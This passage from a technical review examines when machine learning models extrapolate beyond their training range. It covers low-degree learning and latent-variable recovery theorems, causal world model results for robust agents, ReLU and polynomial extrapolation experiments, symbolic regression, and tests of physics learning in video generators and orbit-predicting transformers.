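A deeper limitation is that the theorem relies entirely on the tasks. As the number of tasks grows, the difficulty of computing Φ has a negligible effect on which variables the learner chooses, and so does the process that turned latent variables into observations. If people asked about the position of the first switch less often than they asked whether the switches agree, the same learner would choose the lamps. The theorem guarantees that the learner finds the variables in which the tasks are simplest. We have to assume that these variables also generated the data, which is often reasonable because people tend to ask about the things that cause what they see.

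The theorem also assumes unlimited tasks and a learner that finds the simplest solution. Zhang and colleagues tested a more realistic case by training small networks on data with ten latent and ten observed variables. Each task was a random product of at most two, three or four latent variables. They measured how accurately a linear function could recover the latent variables from the network's representation. For all three limits, the error was much lower after training on 64 tasks than on one.

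The tasks with up to four variables are the better test because fewer of the ten latent variables were probably used as labels by themselves. There are only 55 products of one or two variables, so if each product was equally likely, about seven of the latent variables would have been labels among the 64 tasks. With up to four variables there are 385 products, and under the same assumption fewer than two of the latent variables would have been labels on average.

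### The architecture has to suit the tasks

The results so far measure degree in products of the variables, but an architecture may favour a different basis. Zhang and colleagues call that basis compatible if it keeps the degree of every product the same. The recovery theorem still holds for a compatible basis but can fail badly for others. For any k up to d, they construct a basis for which the simplest representation still contains all the information, but recovering at least one latent variable from it takes a function of degree k or more.

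For two switches, suppose an architecture has a penalty of 1 for multiplying the representation's two outputs and 2 for reading the first output alone. If the representation outputs the switches, the common task z₁ has a penalty of 2 and the rarer task z₁z₂ has a penalty of 1. If it outputs the lamps, z₁ is the product of the two outputs, so the penalties are reversed. Because z₁ is more common, the lamps give a lower average penalty, and the learner chooses them even though the tasks favour the switches.

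In practice, the activation function is one cause of such mismatches. In their experiments on binary data, Zhang and colleagues used units that square their input, because preliminary tests showed that the low-degree bias and the recovery of latent variables were both very sensitive to the activation function. They also mixed such units into ordinary networks to improve extrapolation on polynomials and simple motion. We therefore need to check that a trained network has a low-degree bias before applying a theorem about low-degree learners to it.

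### When the true latent variables help with extrapolation

Suppose the training data give the correct output for every case except the one where both switches are −1. The learner chooses the lowest-degree function that fits the other three cases, in terms of either the lamps or the switches.

| Target | Lowest-degree fit on the lamps | Lowest-degree fit on the switches | Correct value in the unseen case | Prediction from lamps | Prediction from switches |
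|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 1 + x₁ − x₂ | z₁ | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| z₁z₂ | x₁ | z₁ + z₂ − 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 |

The learner that uses the true latent variables predicts the first target correctly, while the one that uses the observations is off by 4. The results are reversed for the second target. Recovering the latent variables improves extrapolation only if the target is simple in terms of them.

Zhang and colleagues state a general theorem about this benefit, but part of it is wrong. In their setting, at most r of the d latent variables are −1 in training, while any number can be −1 in testing. The target is a product of q latent variables, where q is at least the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible training cases, rounded up. With d = 10 and r = 2, there are 56 possible training cases, so q is at least 6. They also assume that using the latent variables lowers the degree of the solution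 by at least q − r. They conclude that the lowest-degree direct solution has a mean squared error above 1 on the test distribution, while a solution based on the true latent variables has zero error.

The proof of the second claim is flawed because it equates two functions of different degrees. It relies on the solution based on latent variables having degree at most r, and on only one function of such low degree fitting the training data, to conclude that this solution is the target. But the target has degree q, which is always greater than r, so the low-degree solution matches it only on the training data. By the bound that Abbe and colleagues proved for products of more than r variables, the low-degree solution's mean squared error over all inputs is also above 1, so it fails by the same standard as the direct solution.

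Using the full product of q variables as the second stage would give zero error, but a preference for low degree wouldn't select it. It would also violate the theorem's assumption. The direct solution has degree at most q, so a second stage of degree q doesn't lower the degree.

A corrected version is easy to prove with a uniqueness result by Abbe and colleagues, which Zhang and colleagues already use. If the target has degree at most r in the latent variables, and the learner has the correct latent variables for every input, then the lowest-degree fit is exactly right on every input. A function of degree at most r has one weight for each group of up to r variables. The training data contain one case for each such group, in which the variables in that group are −1 and the rest are 1. For d = 10 and r = 2, there are 56 weights and 56 training cases, and we can solve for the weights one at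 a time, starting with the smallest group. A direct fit to the observed variables has no such guarantee, because the target may have a higher degree in those variables.

The two-switch example is the case d = 2 and r = 1. The corrected theorem covers the target z₁, which has degree 1, but not z₁z₂, which has degree 2.

The experiment that Zhang and colleagues ran to support their theorem in fact fits the corrected version. One target was x₁x₄x₅, where

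x₁ = z₁, x₄ = z₁z₂z₃z₄ and x₅ = z₁z₂z₃z₄z₅.

Every squared variable equals 1, so the target reduces to z₁z₅, which has degree 2. The training data had r = 2. The other target, x₁x₃ + 0.5x₁x₅x₆, reduces in the same way to z₂z₃ + 0.5z₆. Networks given the true latent variables extrapolated correctly on both targets, and networks given only the observations did not.

### The representation also has to extrapolate

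The experimenters supplied the true latent variables for every test case, and the two-switch example also assumes that the learner is given them. A learner that must find the representation from the same limited data faces the original problem again. To recover z₁ from the lamps, it needs the formula x₁x₂. The lower-degree formula 1 + x₁ − x₂ gives the same values in the three cases it has seen, but gives the wrong value, 3, in the fourth.

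Requiring the representation's outputs to be −1 or 1 rules out that formula, but two functions, x₁x₂ and the larger of x₁ and −x₂, still fit the three cases. Only x₁x₂ is correct in the fourth case, but both have degree 2. The recovery theorem doesn't distinguish between them either, because any representation that is right on every input in the training range satisfies the theorem's definition of a world model.

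The benefit is more realistic when the representation and the final task are learned from different data. For example, a network might learn about switches from a large dataset that includes every combination, then learn a new rule from a small dataset that lacks one of them. The missing combination is outside the new rule's training range, but the representation has already been trained on it. The corrected theorem applies under those conditions. If no dataset contains the missing combination, something else has to guarantee that the representation is correct for it.

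### What robust behaviour implies about the agent

Some researchers have also proved results in the opposite direction, from extrapolating well to recovering the generating process. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that keeps making good decisions under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of the process that generates its data. A causal model specifies which variables influence which others and how strongly, so it can be used to predict the effects of an intervention. The latent variables of Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, are a list that doesn't specify how the variables influence each other.

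The proof's central idea is to work out probabilities from the point at which the agent switches its guess. Suppose an agent earns 1 for guessing correctly whether a lamp is on and 0 otherwise. Normally, the lamp is on with probability θ. Now suppose a change to the environment leaves the lamp alone with probability λ and forces it off otherwise. The lamp is then on with probability λθ, so an optimal agent guesses "on" only if λθ is above 0.5. If the agent switches its guess at λ = 0.625, then θ must be 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.

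Repeating this while holding a switch up, and then while holding it down, gives the probability that the lamp is on in each case. If the probabilities differ, the switch influences the lamp. A correlation between switch and lamp wouldn't be enough for the agent to succeed, because it could disappear once someone else controls the switch.

The guesses of a nearly optimal agent determine θ slightly less precisely. If its expected reward is never more than 0.02 below the best possible, it can guess wrongly only when λθ is within 0.01 of ½. If its guess changes at λ = 0.625, θ must therefore lie between 0.784 and 0.816. Because of this margin, the recovered causal model is approximate and could miss a very weak influence.

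The theorem requires several assumptions:

- The agent makes a single decision, and that decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its reward. Guessing the state of a lamp qualifies, but controlling the lamp does not.
- No single policy is optimal under every change. Otherwise, the agent could use that policy throughout and would never need to know what had changed.
- The agent is optimal, or nearly so, under every random mixture of interventions that alter individual variables, including variables it can't observe.
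- The environment is not one of a negligible set of exceptions in which probabilities happen to balance exactly.

Even then, the theorem recovers only the part of the causal model that is relevant to the reward. It also takes the variables as given, since the interventions act on them, so it doesn't explain how to discover the switches from the lamps.

The third assumption is very demanding because it requires good performance under changes that the agent may never have experienced, which is the ability that theories of extrapolation try to explain. A good test score, or even success under a few shifts, doesn't satisfy it. The theorem is more useful in reverse, where it implies that if an agent has not learned the relevant causal relationships, some mixture of interventions will make it perform badly.

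*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a similar result for agents that act over many steps and pursue many different goals. The environment has finitely many states, which the agent can observe and can always reach. Suppose an action succeeds with an unknown probability θ, and the agent has to choose whether to aim for at most r successes in its next 100 attempts or for more than r. A perfect agent changes its choice when r passes the median number of successes. This median is always within 1 of 100θ, so the value of r at which the agent switches gives θ to within about 0.01. The guaranteed error is larger for an agent that fails somewhat more often than necessary, but it still falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of steps in the goal.

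This result requires long goals. The same paper proves that an optimal agent that plans only for the next step doesn't need to learn the transition probabilities, the chances that each action leads to each state. To choose correctly between two actions, it only needs to know which is more likely to succeed, and the better choice is the same whether the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.3 or 0.6 and 0.5.

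In these theorems, an agent's success implies that the recovered model is approximately true. Older results in decision theory don't guarantee this. For example, Leonard Savage showed that an agent whose choices satisfy certain consistency rules behaves as if it had beliefs and maximised expected utility, but those beliefs may be false. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) continues the newer work for decisions under uncertainty. It calls its results selection theorems, meaning proofs that any agent that performs well enough must have a certain structure.

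The proofs by Richens and Everitt and in *General agents contain world models* recover the model from the agent's choices, so they don't show how the agent makes those choices. A table listing the best response to every intervention or every goal would pass the same tests, and an observer could extract the same causal model from it. Such a table would be impossibly large for most environments, so a successful agent probably computes its responses from something more compact. But the theorems don't prove that this is an internal representation of the environment's variables, as the usual definitions of a world model require. Establishing that requires examining the agent's internal activity.

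## Experiments on polynomials and other curves

Experimenters who generate data from a chosen curve can check a model's predictions at any distance from the training range. Trained networks may behave differently there from an ideal learner that prefers low-degree polynomials. Xu and colleagues cite two papers from 1992 that reported that neural networks failed to extrapolate simple polynomials, and use experiments and proofs to explain what the networks do instead.

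### Why ReLU networks continue in straight lines

A ReLU network becomes linear past its last corner, but that corner could be far from the data. To find out where networks become linear, Xu and colleagues trained them on quadratics, cosines, square roots and sums of absolute values, with up to eight inputs. For each of more than 2,000 combinations of dataset and training settings, they followed 5,000 random directions outwards from the edge of the training range and fitted a straight line to the network's predictions along each. More than 96% of the fits had an R² above 0.99, where 1 means a perfect line. Even x² between 1 and 11 gives an R² of about 0.96, so this threshold is a little lenient, but the predictions were clearly straighter than a quadratic.

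Each unit computes max(0, w·x + b) for some weights w and constant b. At distance t from the origin in direction v, the unit's input is t(w·v) + b. Once t exceeds |b/(w·v)|, the input's sign no longer changes, so the unit stays off or stays linear. Only units with w·v close to zero can still switch on or off at large t, and in a very wide network with random weights their share falls roughly as 1/t. Xu and colleagues prove that the slope of a two-layer network approaches a constant at this rate, assuming infinite width and infinitesimally small training steps.

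More data inside the training range doesn't stop a ReLU network from continuing in a straight line past its last corner. Rocha and colleagues fitted x² with networks of twelve ReLU units, using between 5 and 150 evenly spaced points. The error inside the range fell from 0.399 to 0.052, but the number of corners the network used only rose from 10 to 12. The extra data mostly helped the network place its corners better.

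Other activation functions produce other shapes. *A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering* (2025) trained three networks, with ReLU, tanh and sigmoid units, on two years of data on settlement, which is how far the ground sinks under a load. All three fitted the training data to within about 3 mm. The ReLU network then predicted steady further settlement, while the tanh and sigmoid networks levelled off and underestimated the settlement at year 10 by 39%. Real settlement does level off eventually, so these two had roughly the right shape, but the activation function determined when their predictions levelled off.

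### Linear targets need data in every direction

Networks that continue in straight lines should do well when the target is itself a straight line, and they do if the data cover enough directions. Consider a small network with one input,

f(x) = a·max(x, 0) + b·max(−x, 0).

If the target is 3x, a training point at x = 1 determines that a = 3, but b has no effect on the output there. Training therefore leaves b at its initial value, and the prediction at x = −1 depends on that arbitrary value. Adding a training point at x = −1 determines b. Ordinary linear regression without a constant term needs only one of the two points.

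Xu and colleagues prove that an infinitely wide two-layer network learns a linear function of d inputs exactly from 2d examples, two in opposite directions along each of d perpendicular axes. With random examples, it is enough for the training range to cover every direction from the origin. In their experiments, networks trained on inputs up to 5 or 10 in size extrapolated linear targets well to 20 or 50. Errors were much larger when one input was fixed at 0.1 in training, or when some inputs were never negative.

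### Building the nonlinearity in

Xu and colleagues found that replacing every ReLU with a square worked for extrapolating a quadratic with two-layer networks, but not with four-layer ones. They trained the networks on inputs between −1 and 1 and tested them up to 5. The two-layer network did better because it could only compute polynomials of degree 2 or lower, which include the target. A four-layer network squares three times in a row, so it can reach degree 8. By the Chebyshev bound, an error of 0.001 inside the training range can grow to 0.05 at x = 5 for degree 2, but to about 46,000 for degree 8.

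The same idea works for more complicated tasks. To find the shortest route through a network of roads, the Bellman–Ford algorithm repeatedly updates the distance to each junction by adding each neighbour's distance to the length of the connecting road and keeping the smallest sum. Taking the minimum is the only nonlinear step. Xu and colleagues built this step into a graph neural network, in which small ReLU networks process each neighbour and a fixed operation combines the results. The ReLU networks then only had to learn to add. After training on graphs of 20 to 40 nodes, this version extrapolated well to graphs of 50 to 70 nodes with longer connections. A version that summed the results instead did not, although the choice mattered much less inside the training range.

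Engineers can also put the nonlinearity into the inputs. For stars moving under gravity, Xu and colleagues gave the network the mass of each neighbouring star times its displacement, divided by the cube of its distance. This added no information, because the network already had the masses and positions, but it reduced the rest of the task to sums. Predictions for unseen masses and distances improved, though choosing that input required knowing the law of gravity.

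### Letting the network choose

Zhang and colleagues tried to reduce the need for such exact knowledge by offering the network several activation functions at once. In a four-layer network, they kept half the ReLUs, replaced a quarter with squares and replaced a quarter with the identity function, which passes its input on unchanged. In the terms of their theory, this makes the network's basis more compatible with polynomials. The identity units help with odd powers. For example,

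x³ = ¼[(x² + x)² − (x² − x)²],

so a network can build a cube by squaring twice, as long as an identity unit carries x past the first squaring.

The experiments used 50 random polynomials of each degree from 1 to 3, with training on [−1, 1) and testing on [−2, 2). The mixed networks had lower test errors than pure ReLU networks at every degree. The improvement was large for degrees 2 and 3, while both kinds of network extrapolated straight lines fairly well.

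The test is easier than it may appear. Half of the test interval lies inside the training range, which roughly halves the average error. If a model fits x² perfectly between −1 and 1 and follows the tangents beyond that, its mean squared error is 0.2 outside the training range but only 0.1 over the whole test interval. The test inputs also extend only twice as far from zero as the training inputs. The tangent is off by 1 at x = 2 but by 16 at x = 5.

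Zhang and colleagues attribute their result to a bias towards simple functions, which leads the network to use whichever units suit the task. Some such bias seems necessary, because a four-layer network with square units can still produce polynomials of degree 8. But Zhang and colleagues used much stronger weight decay than Xu and colleagues and a narrower test range, and either could explain part of the difference between their result and that of the four-layer network that failed. All the targets in this experiment were polynomials, so it can't show whether the network would use suitable units if the target were a sine.

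### Sine or polynomial

Aguilar and colleagues tested which kind of function a model fits when more than one kind closely matches the training data. They trained models on noise-free values of sin(x) between −π and π, where sin(x) and its degree-9 Taylor polynomial are almost identical, and tested them between π and 3π. Besides the neural network described earlier, they tried ordinary least squares and SINDy, which builds a formula from a few terms on a list of candidates. They also tried two pretrained models without changing their weights: TabPFN, which predicts values in tables, and TimesFM, which forecasts time series.

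The table gives the average error as a percentage of the average size of the true values, so always predicting zero would score 100%.

| Model | Input x, inside range | Input x, outside | Sine and cosine inputs, inside range | Sine and cosine inputs, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | – | – | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SINDy | 0.0% | over 9,999% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Neural network | 0.3% | 155.9% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
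| TabPFN | 0.2% | 226.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| TimesFM | – | 8.9% | – | 1.0% |

Sine and cosine inputs help because they repeat. Every test point then has the same features as some point in the training range, so the models no longer have to extrapolate. With these inputs, TabPFN, which can't extrapolate, went from the worst result among the neural models to nearly perfect.

With x as the input, SINDy searched for a sparse polynomial and found one that fitted better than the neural network but was far more wrong outside the range. Its predictions there were closer to the Taylor polynomial, with an error of 42.5%, than to the sine that had produced the data. When the data came from the Taylor polynomial instead, SINDy extrapolated with an error of 0.0%. Its preference for short formulas worked only when the true function could be written with a few powers of x.

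TimesFM has the opposite bias, towards repeating curves. It continued the sine fairly well from raw values, but it still predicted something close to a sine when its data came from the Taylor polynomial. Its success on the sine therefore came from this existing bias.

A similar test used x² and 4^(x−1), which are equal at x = 1 and x = 2 and close in between. At x = 10 they are 100 and 262,144. Taking the logarithm of both x and y turns x² into a straight line, while taking the logarithm of y alone does this for the exponential. Aguilar and colleagues fitted straight lines to noisy data between 1 and 2 and tested them between 2 and 10:

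| Source of the data | log y against log x, outside | log y against x, outside |
|---|---|---|
| x² | 3.2% | over 9,999% |
| 4^(x−1) | 99.8% | 12.8% |

In this test, the fit inside the range did hint at which line was correct, since the correct line had an error of about 1% there and the wrong one about 3%.

### Correct features are not enough

On data from x², a neural network trained on the logarithms of both the input and the output still had an error of 83.3% outside the training range, compared with 3.2% for the straight line. Unlike sines and cosines, logarithms don't bring the test points back into the training range, so the model still has to extrapolate. The neural network did not continue the straight line.

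Aguilar and colleagues found the same pattern in four tasks from the natural sciences. For the two classification tasks, the table gives the AUROC, which is the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

| Task | Measure outside the training distribution | Standard approach | With added knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
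| Simulated chemical reaction | Error | 24.4% | 0.0% |
| Orbital periods of exoplanets | Error | 79.0% | 2.1% |
| Finding protein-coding DNA in five new species | AUROC | 0.445 to 0.824 | 0.750 to 0.960 |
| Finding tumours in images from a new hospital | AUROC | 0.754 | 0.984 |

In the chemistry and exoplanet tasks, linear or sparse models did better than neural networks, which had errors of 16.9% and 60.9% even when given the same features. For the exoplanets, least squares recovered exponents of 1.493 and −0.493, close to the 1.5 and −0.5 of Kepler's third law. However, astronomers often use that law to calculate a planet's orbital distance from its period, so some of this agreement may be circular.

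The classification results are less clear as evidence about extrapolation. The DNA features reflect known biology, such as the three-letter code for amino acids, but they also raised the best AUROC on the training species from 0.776 to 0.962, so they may simply be better features whether or not the model is extrapolating. For the tumour images, Aguilar and colleagues corrected differences in staining with a physical model of how dyes absorb light. Standardising the colours of each image worked just as well, with an AUROC of 0.987, so the physical model wasn't essential.

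Giving a model only some of the correct features can make it extrapolate worse than giving it none. In a task with four interacting periodic inputs, supplying the right sines and cosines for only some of them raised the error outside the training range from 0.353 to between 0.503 and 0.599. In another test, Aguilar and colleagues made the frequency of the features 10% too low. Compared with the correct frequency, this reduced the error inside the training range from 0.008 to 0.004 but made the error outside it about 30 times higher. Even with all the correct features, models needed roughly 4ᵈ examples for d periodic inputs, or about 4,000 for six.

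### Searching for a formula

Symbolic regression automates part of the choice by searching for a formula that fits the data. SINDy searches only among weighted sums of terms from a fixed list, so it works poorly if an essential term is missing. Genetic programming, which mutates and recombines whole formulas, can build terms that nobody listed, but the number of possible formulas grows very quickly.

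*Extrapolation and learning equations* (Martius and Lampert, 2016) turned the search for a formula into ordinary network training. The units in its equation learner compute operations such as sines and products, and a penalty pushes most of the weights to zero, leaving a short formula. *Learning Equations for Extrapolation and Control* (2018) added division to the equation learner, which then learned the motion of a cart with a pendulum from only two random runs.

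*Complex Equation Learner* (Garmaev, Gauché and Fink, 2026) uses a small example to explain why models that include division are difficult to train. Suppose the data come from 1/x and the model is 1/(x + a), so the correct value of a is 0. If a is positive, data points between −a and 0 push it further from zero, while all the others push it closer. These pushes can largely cancel, so training makes little progress. The paper's method lets the weights take complex values during training, which allows a to go around this obstacle.

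Formula search can work when nobody knows the true formula. *Estimating Calabi-Yau Hypersurface and Triangulation Counts with Equation Learners* (2018) used an equation learner to estimate how many ways certain geometric objects from string theory can be divided into simple pieces. It extrapolated to more complex objects much better than an ordinary network. At one size outside the training range, the ordinary network's average prediction for the logarithm of the count was 10.3 instead of 10.9, so its typical estimate of the count was too low by a factor of about 1.7.

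Recent results are mixed. *L2G-SR* (2026), which uses a language model to help search for formulas, had the lowest out-of-distribution error of the methods compared on synthetic equations from four sciences. On one oscillation problem, 91% of its predictions were within 1% of the correct value, excluding the 5% of test points with the largest relative errors. In the same comparison, another method had a normalised error of 0.0007 on materials science but 6,550 on physics. Always predicting the average would give an error of about 1. A slightly wrong formula can produce much larger errors outside the training range than a network whose output levels off.

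A search can also return a formula that is neither simple nor reliable. In *Decomposable Neural Symbolic Regression* (2025), the search program PySR returned one formula with the denominator sinh(sinh(cosh(exp(sinh(6.28x₁))))). *TetrisCNN for interpretable detection of phases of matter* (2026) used symbolic regression to approximate a neural network trained on data from quantum experiments. A simple polynomial described the boundary between two phases of matter and worked perfectly on all out-of-distribution tests. For a continuous quantity, though, no formula was at once simple, accurate on familiar data and reliable on new data. The result also depended on which operations the researchers allowed and how they penalised complexity.

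### Measuring a network's effective degree

Most networks never produce a formula, so their degree is not obvious. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, propose a way to estimate it. They pick two data points, record the network's output along the straight line between them and approximate it by a sum of Chebyshev polynomials c₀T₀ + c₁T₁ + c₂T₂ and so on. The normalised effective degree is the average of the degrees k, weighted by the size of the coefficients:

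effective degree = Σ k|c_k| / Σ |c_k|.

They then average over many pairs of points. Along the path from 0 to 1, for example, x has an effective degree of 0.5, x² 0.75 and x³ about 0.94. These values are lower than the ordinary degrees because the constant term counts as degree 0, but small high-degree terms now have little effect.

On a standard image task, the effective degree tracked the gap between training and test accuracy better than several existing measures. Zhang, Li and colleagues also tracked it during grokking, in which a network first memorises its training data and only much later starts to generalise. In a task on division with remainders, the effective degree rose while the network memorised, peaked around the time it began to generalise, and then fell.

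Effective degree can also serve as a penalty during training. In the more accurate of two tested versions of CLIP, a pretrained model that links images and text, fine-tuning with the penalty raised average accuracy on five shifted image datasets from 53.7% to 55.3%, and accuracy on ordinary test images from 81.4% to 82.2%. The penalty can fail when the simpler features are the wrong ones.

These results concern new images, not extrapolation along a curve. Effective degree is measured along paths between pairs of data points, so it depends only on what the network does between them. It would probably favour the line over the cubic in the three-point example, given enough points between 0 and 2. It could hardly distinguish a sine from its Taylor polynomial, because their values are almost identical throughout the training range.

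### Using knowledge of the true function

Experimenters who know the true function can build a second function that fits the same data, then use it as the target instead. Aguilar and colleagues used this swap to show that TimesFM favoured repeating curves and that SINDy's success depended on the target. Without it, a good result may only show that the experimenter chose a bias that suited the target. For example, an ordinary ReLU network could extrapolate better than a network of squares if the target followed x² within the training range and continued along its tangents outside it.

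Researchers can also use the same knowledge to choose between finished models. *Informed Equation Learning* (2021) selected its formulas partly by their accuracy on 40 points from outside the training range. Garmaev and colleagues use low extrapolation error as a practical sign that a method has found the true formula, since many equivalent formulas look different on paper. Extrapolation error is a reasonable way to score methods on a benchmark, but a scientist with data only from the training range couldn't use it to select a formula.

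A scientist can choose between models by testing them on held-out data from the outer edge of the available range. Aguilar and colleagues tried this in 300 trials with sin(x), choosing among sine and cosine features, polynomials of degree 7 and 9, and raw x. Validation near the edge chose the sine and cosine features every time. Ordinary cross-validation chose them in 81.3% of trials and a polynomial in the rest. However, both methods could choose the correct features only because they were already among the candidates.

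## Experiments on learning physical laws

Laws of motion should suit a learner that prefers simple rules. If a ball moves at constant velocity and a camera records its position at regular intervals, then

next position = 2 × current position − previous position.

If a ball moves at constant velocity and is recorded at 3.0 and then at 3.5, its next recorded position will be 4.0, because it moves the same distance at each time step. The height of a falling ball follows the same rule, except that gravity subtracts a constant at each step. Both rules are linear in the recorded positions and hold at any speed, so a network that found them would predict correctly at speeds it had never encountered.

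### Videos of moving balls

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained video generators on simulations of coloured balls. One task showed a ball moving at constant velocity, another showed two balls colliding without losing energy, and a third showed a ball thrown sideways and falling under gravity. The generators were diffusion models trained from scratch, apart from a ready-made component that compresses video. Each received the first three frames, which are enough to work out the velocities, and generated the other 29. Kang and colleagues then located the balls in the generated frames and compared their velocities with the correct ones.

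In training, the balls had radii between 0.7 and 1.5 and speeds between 1 and 4. The out-of-distribution tests used radii of 0.3 to 0.6 or 1.5 to 2.0, speeds of 0 to 0.8 or 4.5 to 6.0, or both.

For constant velocity, a model with 310 million parameters trained on 3 million videos had an average error of 0.012 on new videos from the training distribution. This is almost perfect, since the correct videos had an error of 0.010 by the same measure. On the out-of-distribution (OOD) tests, the model's error was 0.427. More data did not reliably help. The OOD error of a model with 90 million parameters was 0.433 with 30,000 training videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million. Increasing the model's size to 456 million parameters brought no improvement either. Kang and colleagues also fine-tuned Stable Video Diffusion, a generator pretrained on internet videos, but it did worse than the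 90-million-parameter model both inside and outside the training distribution.

### Copying similar training examples

Further experiments suggest that the models relied on nearby training examples instead of applying the rule. In one, the training speeds covered only 1.0 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4.0. When the first frames showed a ball at an intermediate speed, the model tended to speed it up or slow it down towards the speeds in the training data. When the gap was narrower, it kept most balls at the right speed. For collisions, Kang and colleagues left out some combinations of the two initial velocities. Errors stayed low for missing combinations surrounded by training data and were large for those beyond it. A model that fits the data locally can interpolate across a small gap much more easily than it can extrapolate beyond the data.

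In another experiment, the training speeds were 2.5 to 4.0 and the test speeds 1.0 to 2.5. The model made the slow balls move too fast. When the training data included mirrored videos, it sometimes made a slow ball reverse direction. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model had matched the ball to a training video of a ball moving the opposite way. This is plausible if similarity depends on the pixels, because a slow ball barely moves in three frames and so resembles fast balls going in either direction about equally.

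In the clearest case, the training videos showed only red balls and blue squares, so "objects keep their shape" and "red objects are balls" both fit every video. When the model received frames of a red square, it turned the square into a ball, and it made this kind of change in all 1,400 tests. By pairing other attributes in the same way, Kang and colleagues found that the models relied most on colour, then size, then velocity, and least on shape. Replacing the video compressor with one from another model did not change this order.

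The models were much better at handling new combinations of familiar objects. Kang and colleagues built scenes from four of eight object types, which gives 70 possible sets, then trained on some sets and tested on ten others. Human judges found 67% of the generated videos physically implausible after training on 6 sets, 18% after 30 and 10% after 60. The number of training videos grew in proportion to the number of sets, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. However, more data alone had done little to improve results on the OOD tests with single balls.

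### Later video models

NOVA, a later model presented in *Render, Don't Decode* (2026), seems to do better on the same simulations. It stores the motion of objects in a dedicated part of its internal state. In its example videos, balls with radii and velocities outside the training range followed the correct trajectories. These examples are weaker evidence than an average error over thousands of tests, but they suggest that a different architecture can help where more data and parameters did not.

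Models that generate realistic video still make basic mistakes in physics. *PhyGround* (2026) documents collisions after which objects move in directions or at speeds that don't fit their earlier momentum, and its annotators agreed unanimously on the violations it shows for each model. In *PhysRVG* (2026), competing models failed even when an object only had to roll in a straight line, with some objects taking the wrong path and others staying still. Reinforcement learning that rewarded physical accuracy improved the motion of rigid objects. The survey *Aligning Perception, Reasoning, Modeling and Interaction* (2025) also finds a clear gap between how fluent generated videos look and how consistently they obey physics. But rolling balls are common in videos, so these errors may have little to do with extrapolation.

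*PhyCo* (2026) gives the generator physical properties, such as bounciness, as explicit inputs. After training on simulations of bouncing balls, the model could also apply bounciness to a person jumping on a trampoline, who didn't rebound when the value was low. However, the researchers supplied a latent variable that the network would otherwise have had to discover, and the underlying generator's earlier training data presumably included people and trampolines.

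### The same motions without pixels

Video models have to locate the balls before they can learn how the balls move. Zhang and colleagues removed this step by giving a transformer the radius and coordinates of each ball. They trained it on one million sequences of thrown or colliding balls, with radii and speeds in ranges close to those used by Kang and colleagues. They then tested it on 50,000 sequences with larger balls (radii of 1.5 to 2.0) and higher speeds (4.5 to 6.0). The model received three frames and predicted the other 29, using its earlier predictions as input for later ones. A second version used the mixture of activation functions that had improved polynomial extrapolation.

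| Motion | OOD mean squared error, standard transformer | OOD mean squared error, modified transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Thrown ball | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Collision | 0.29 | 0.13 |

Both versions had almost no training error. The modification more than halved the squared error, reducing the typical error by about a third, but the modified network still did not recover the exact law.

The thrown ball required little extrapolation. Every ball falls in the same way regardless of its size or sideways speed, so the network only had to continue the horizontal motion at a constant speed, which is a linear rule and doesn't require squares. The identity units may have helped more than the squares, but Zhang and colleagues added both together, so we can't tell.

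Collisions are harder. If the balls have masses m₁ and m₂ and velocities v₁ and v₂, the first ball's velocity afterwards is

((m₁ − m₂)v₁ + 2m₂v₂) / (m₁ + m₂).

The network has to calculate the masses from the radii and then divide, but neither square units nor identity units can divide. In the collision Zhang and colleagues illustrate, both networks were accurate until the impact, and the modified network was more accurate afterwards.

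### The inductive bias probe

A network can also predict motion accurately without representing the quantities that physicists use to explain it. Johannes Kepler predicted planetary orbits very well by describing them as ellipses with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also accounts for many other kinds of motion. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer trained to predict orbits had learned the force law that Newton used.

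A transformer with 109 million parameters, trained on 10 million simulated solar systems, made predictions with an R² above 0.9999 on new solar systems. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousand times smaller than the error from assuming the planet had not moved.

To find out what the transformer had learned besides orbits, Vafa and colleagues developed the inductive bias probe, which examines how a pretrained model generalises from a few examples of a new task. It works as follows:

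1. The researchers choose a candidate world model, which assigns a state to every input. In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. They generate many small datasets whose outputs depend only on the state. For the orbits, they made 100 datasets of 100 examples, each using a different linear function of the state.
3. They fine-tune a separate copy of the pretrained model on each dataset.
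4. They run all the copies on the same new inputs and record which inputs receive similar predictions.
5. They compare this pattern with that of an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state as its input.

If two planets have nearly the same state (their masses, positions and velocities), any linear function of the state has nearly the same value for both. A model that relies on the state should therefore make similar predictions for them, whichever dataset it was fine-tuned on. The probe measures this similarity instead of accuracy because there are usually several correct ways to generalise from a small dataset.

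The transformer did poorly, often giving similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones. Vafa and colleagues also found weak results for models trained on the board game Othello.

### A nonsensical law of gravitation

Vafa and colleagues then tested gravity directly. Newton's law gives the force between a planet and the sun as

F = G·m₁m₂/r²,

where r is the distance between them. They fine-tuned the transformer on 1% of the forces in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. In a larger test, they fine-tuned it on about 10,000 solar systems and used PySR to search for a formula that described the predicted forces. They repeated the search on five samples and got five different formulas. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. The same search recovered Newton's law all five times from the predictions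 of an oracle that knew the true state.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. A more cautious reading is that the transformer had no force law. PySR returns its best formula even when the predictions follow no simple rule, so the five formulas may only be fits to inaccurate predictions.

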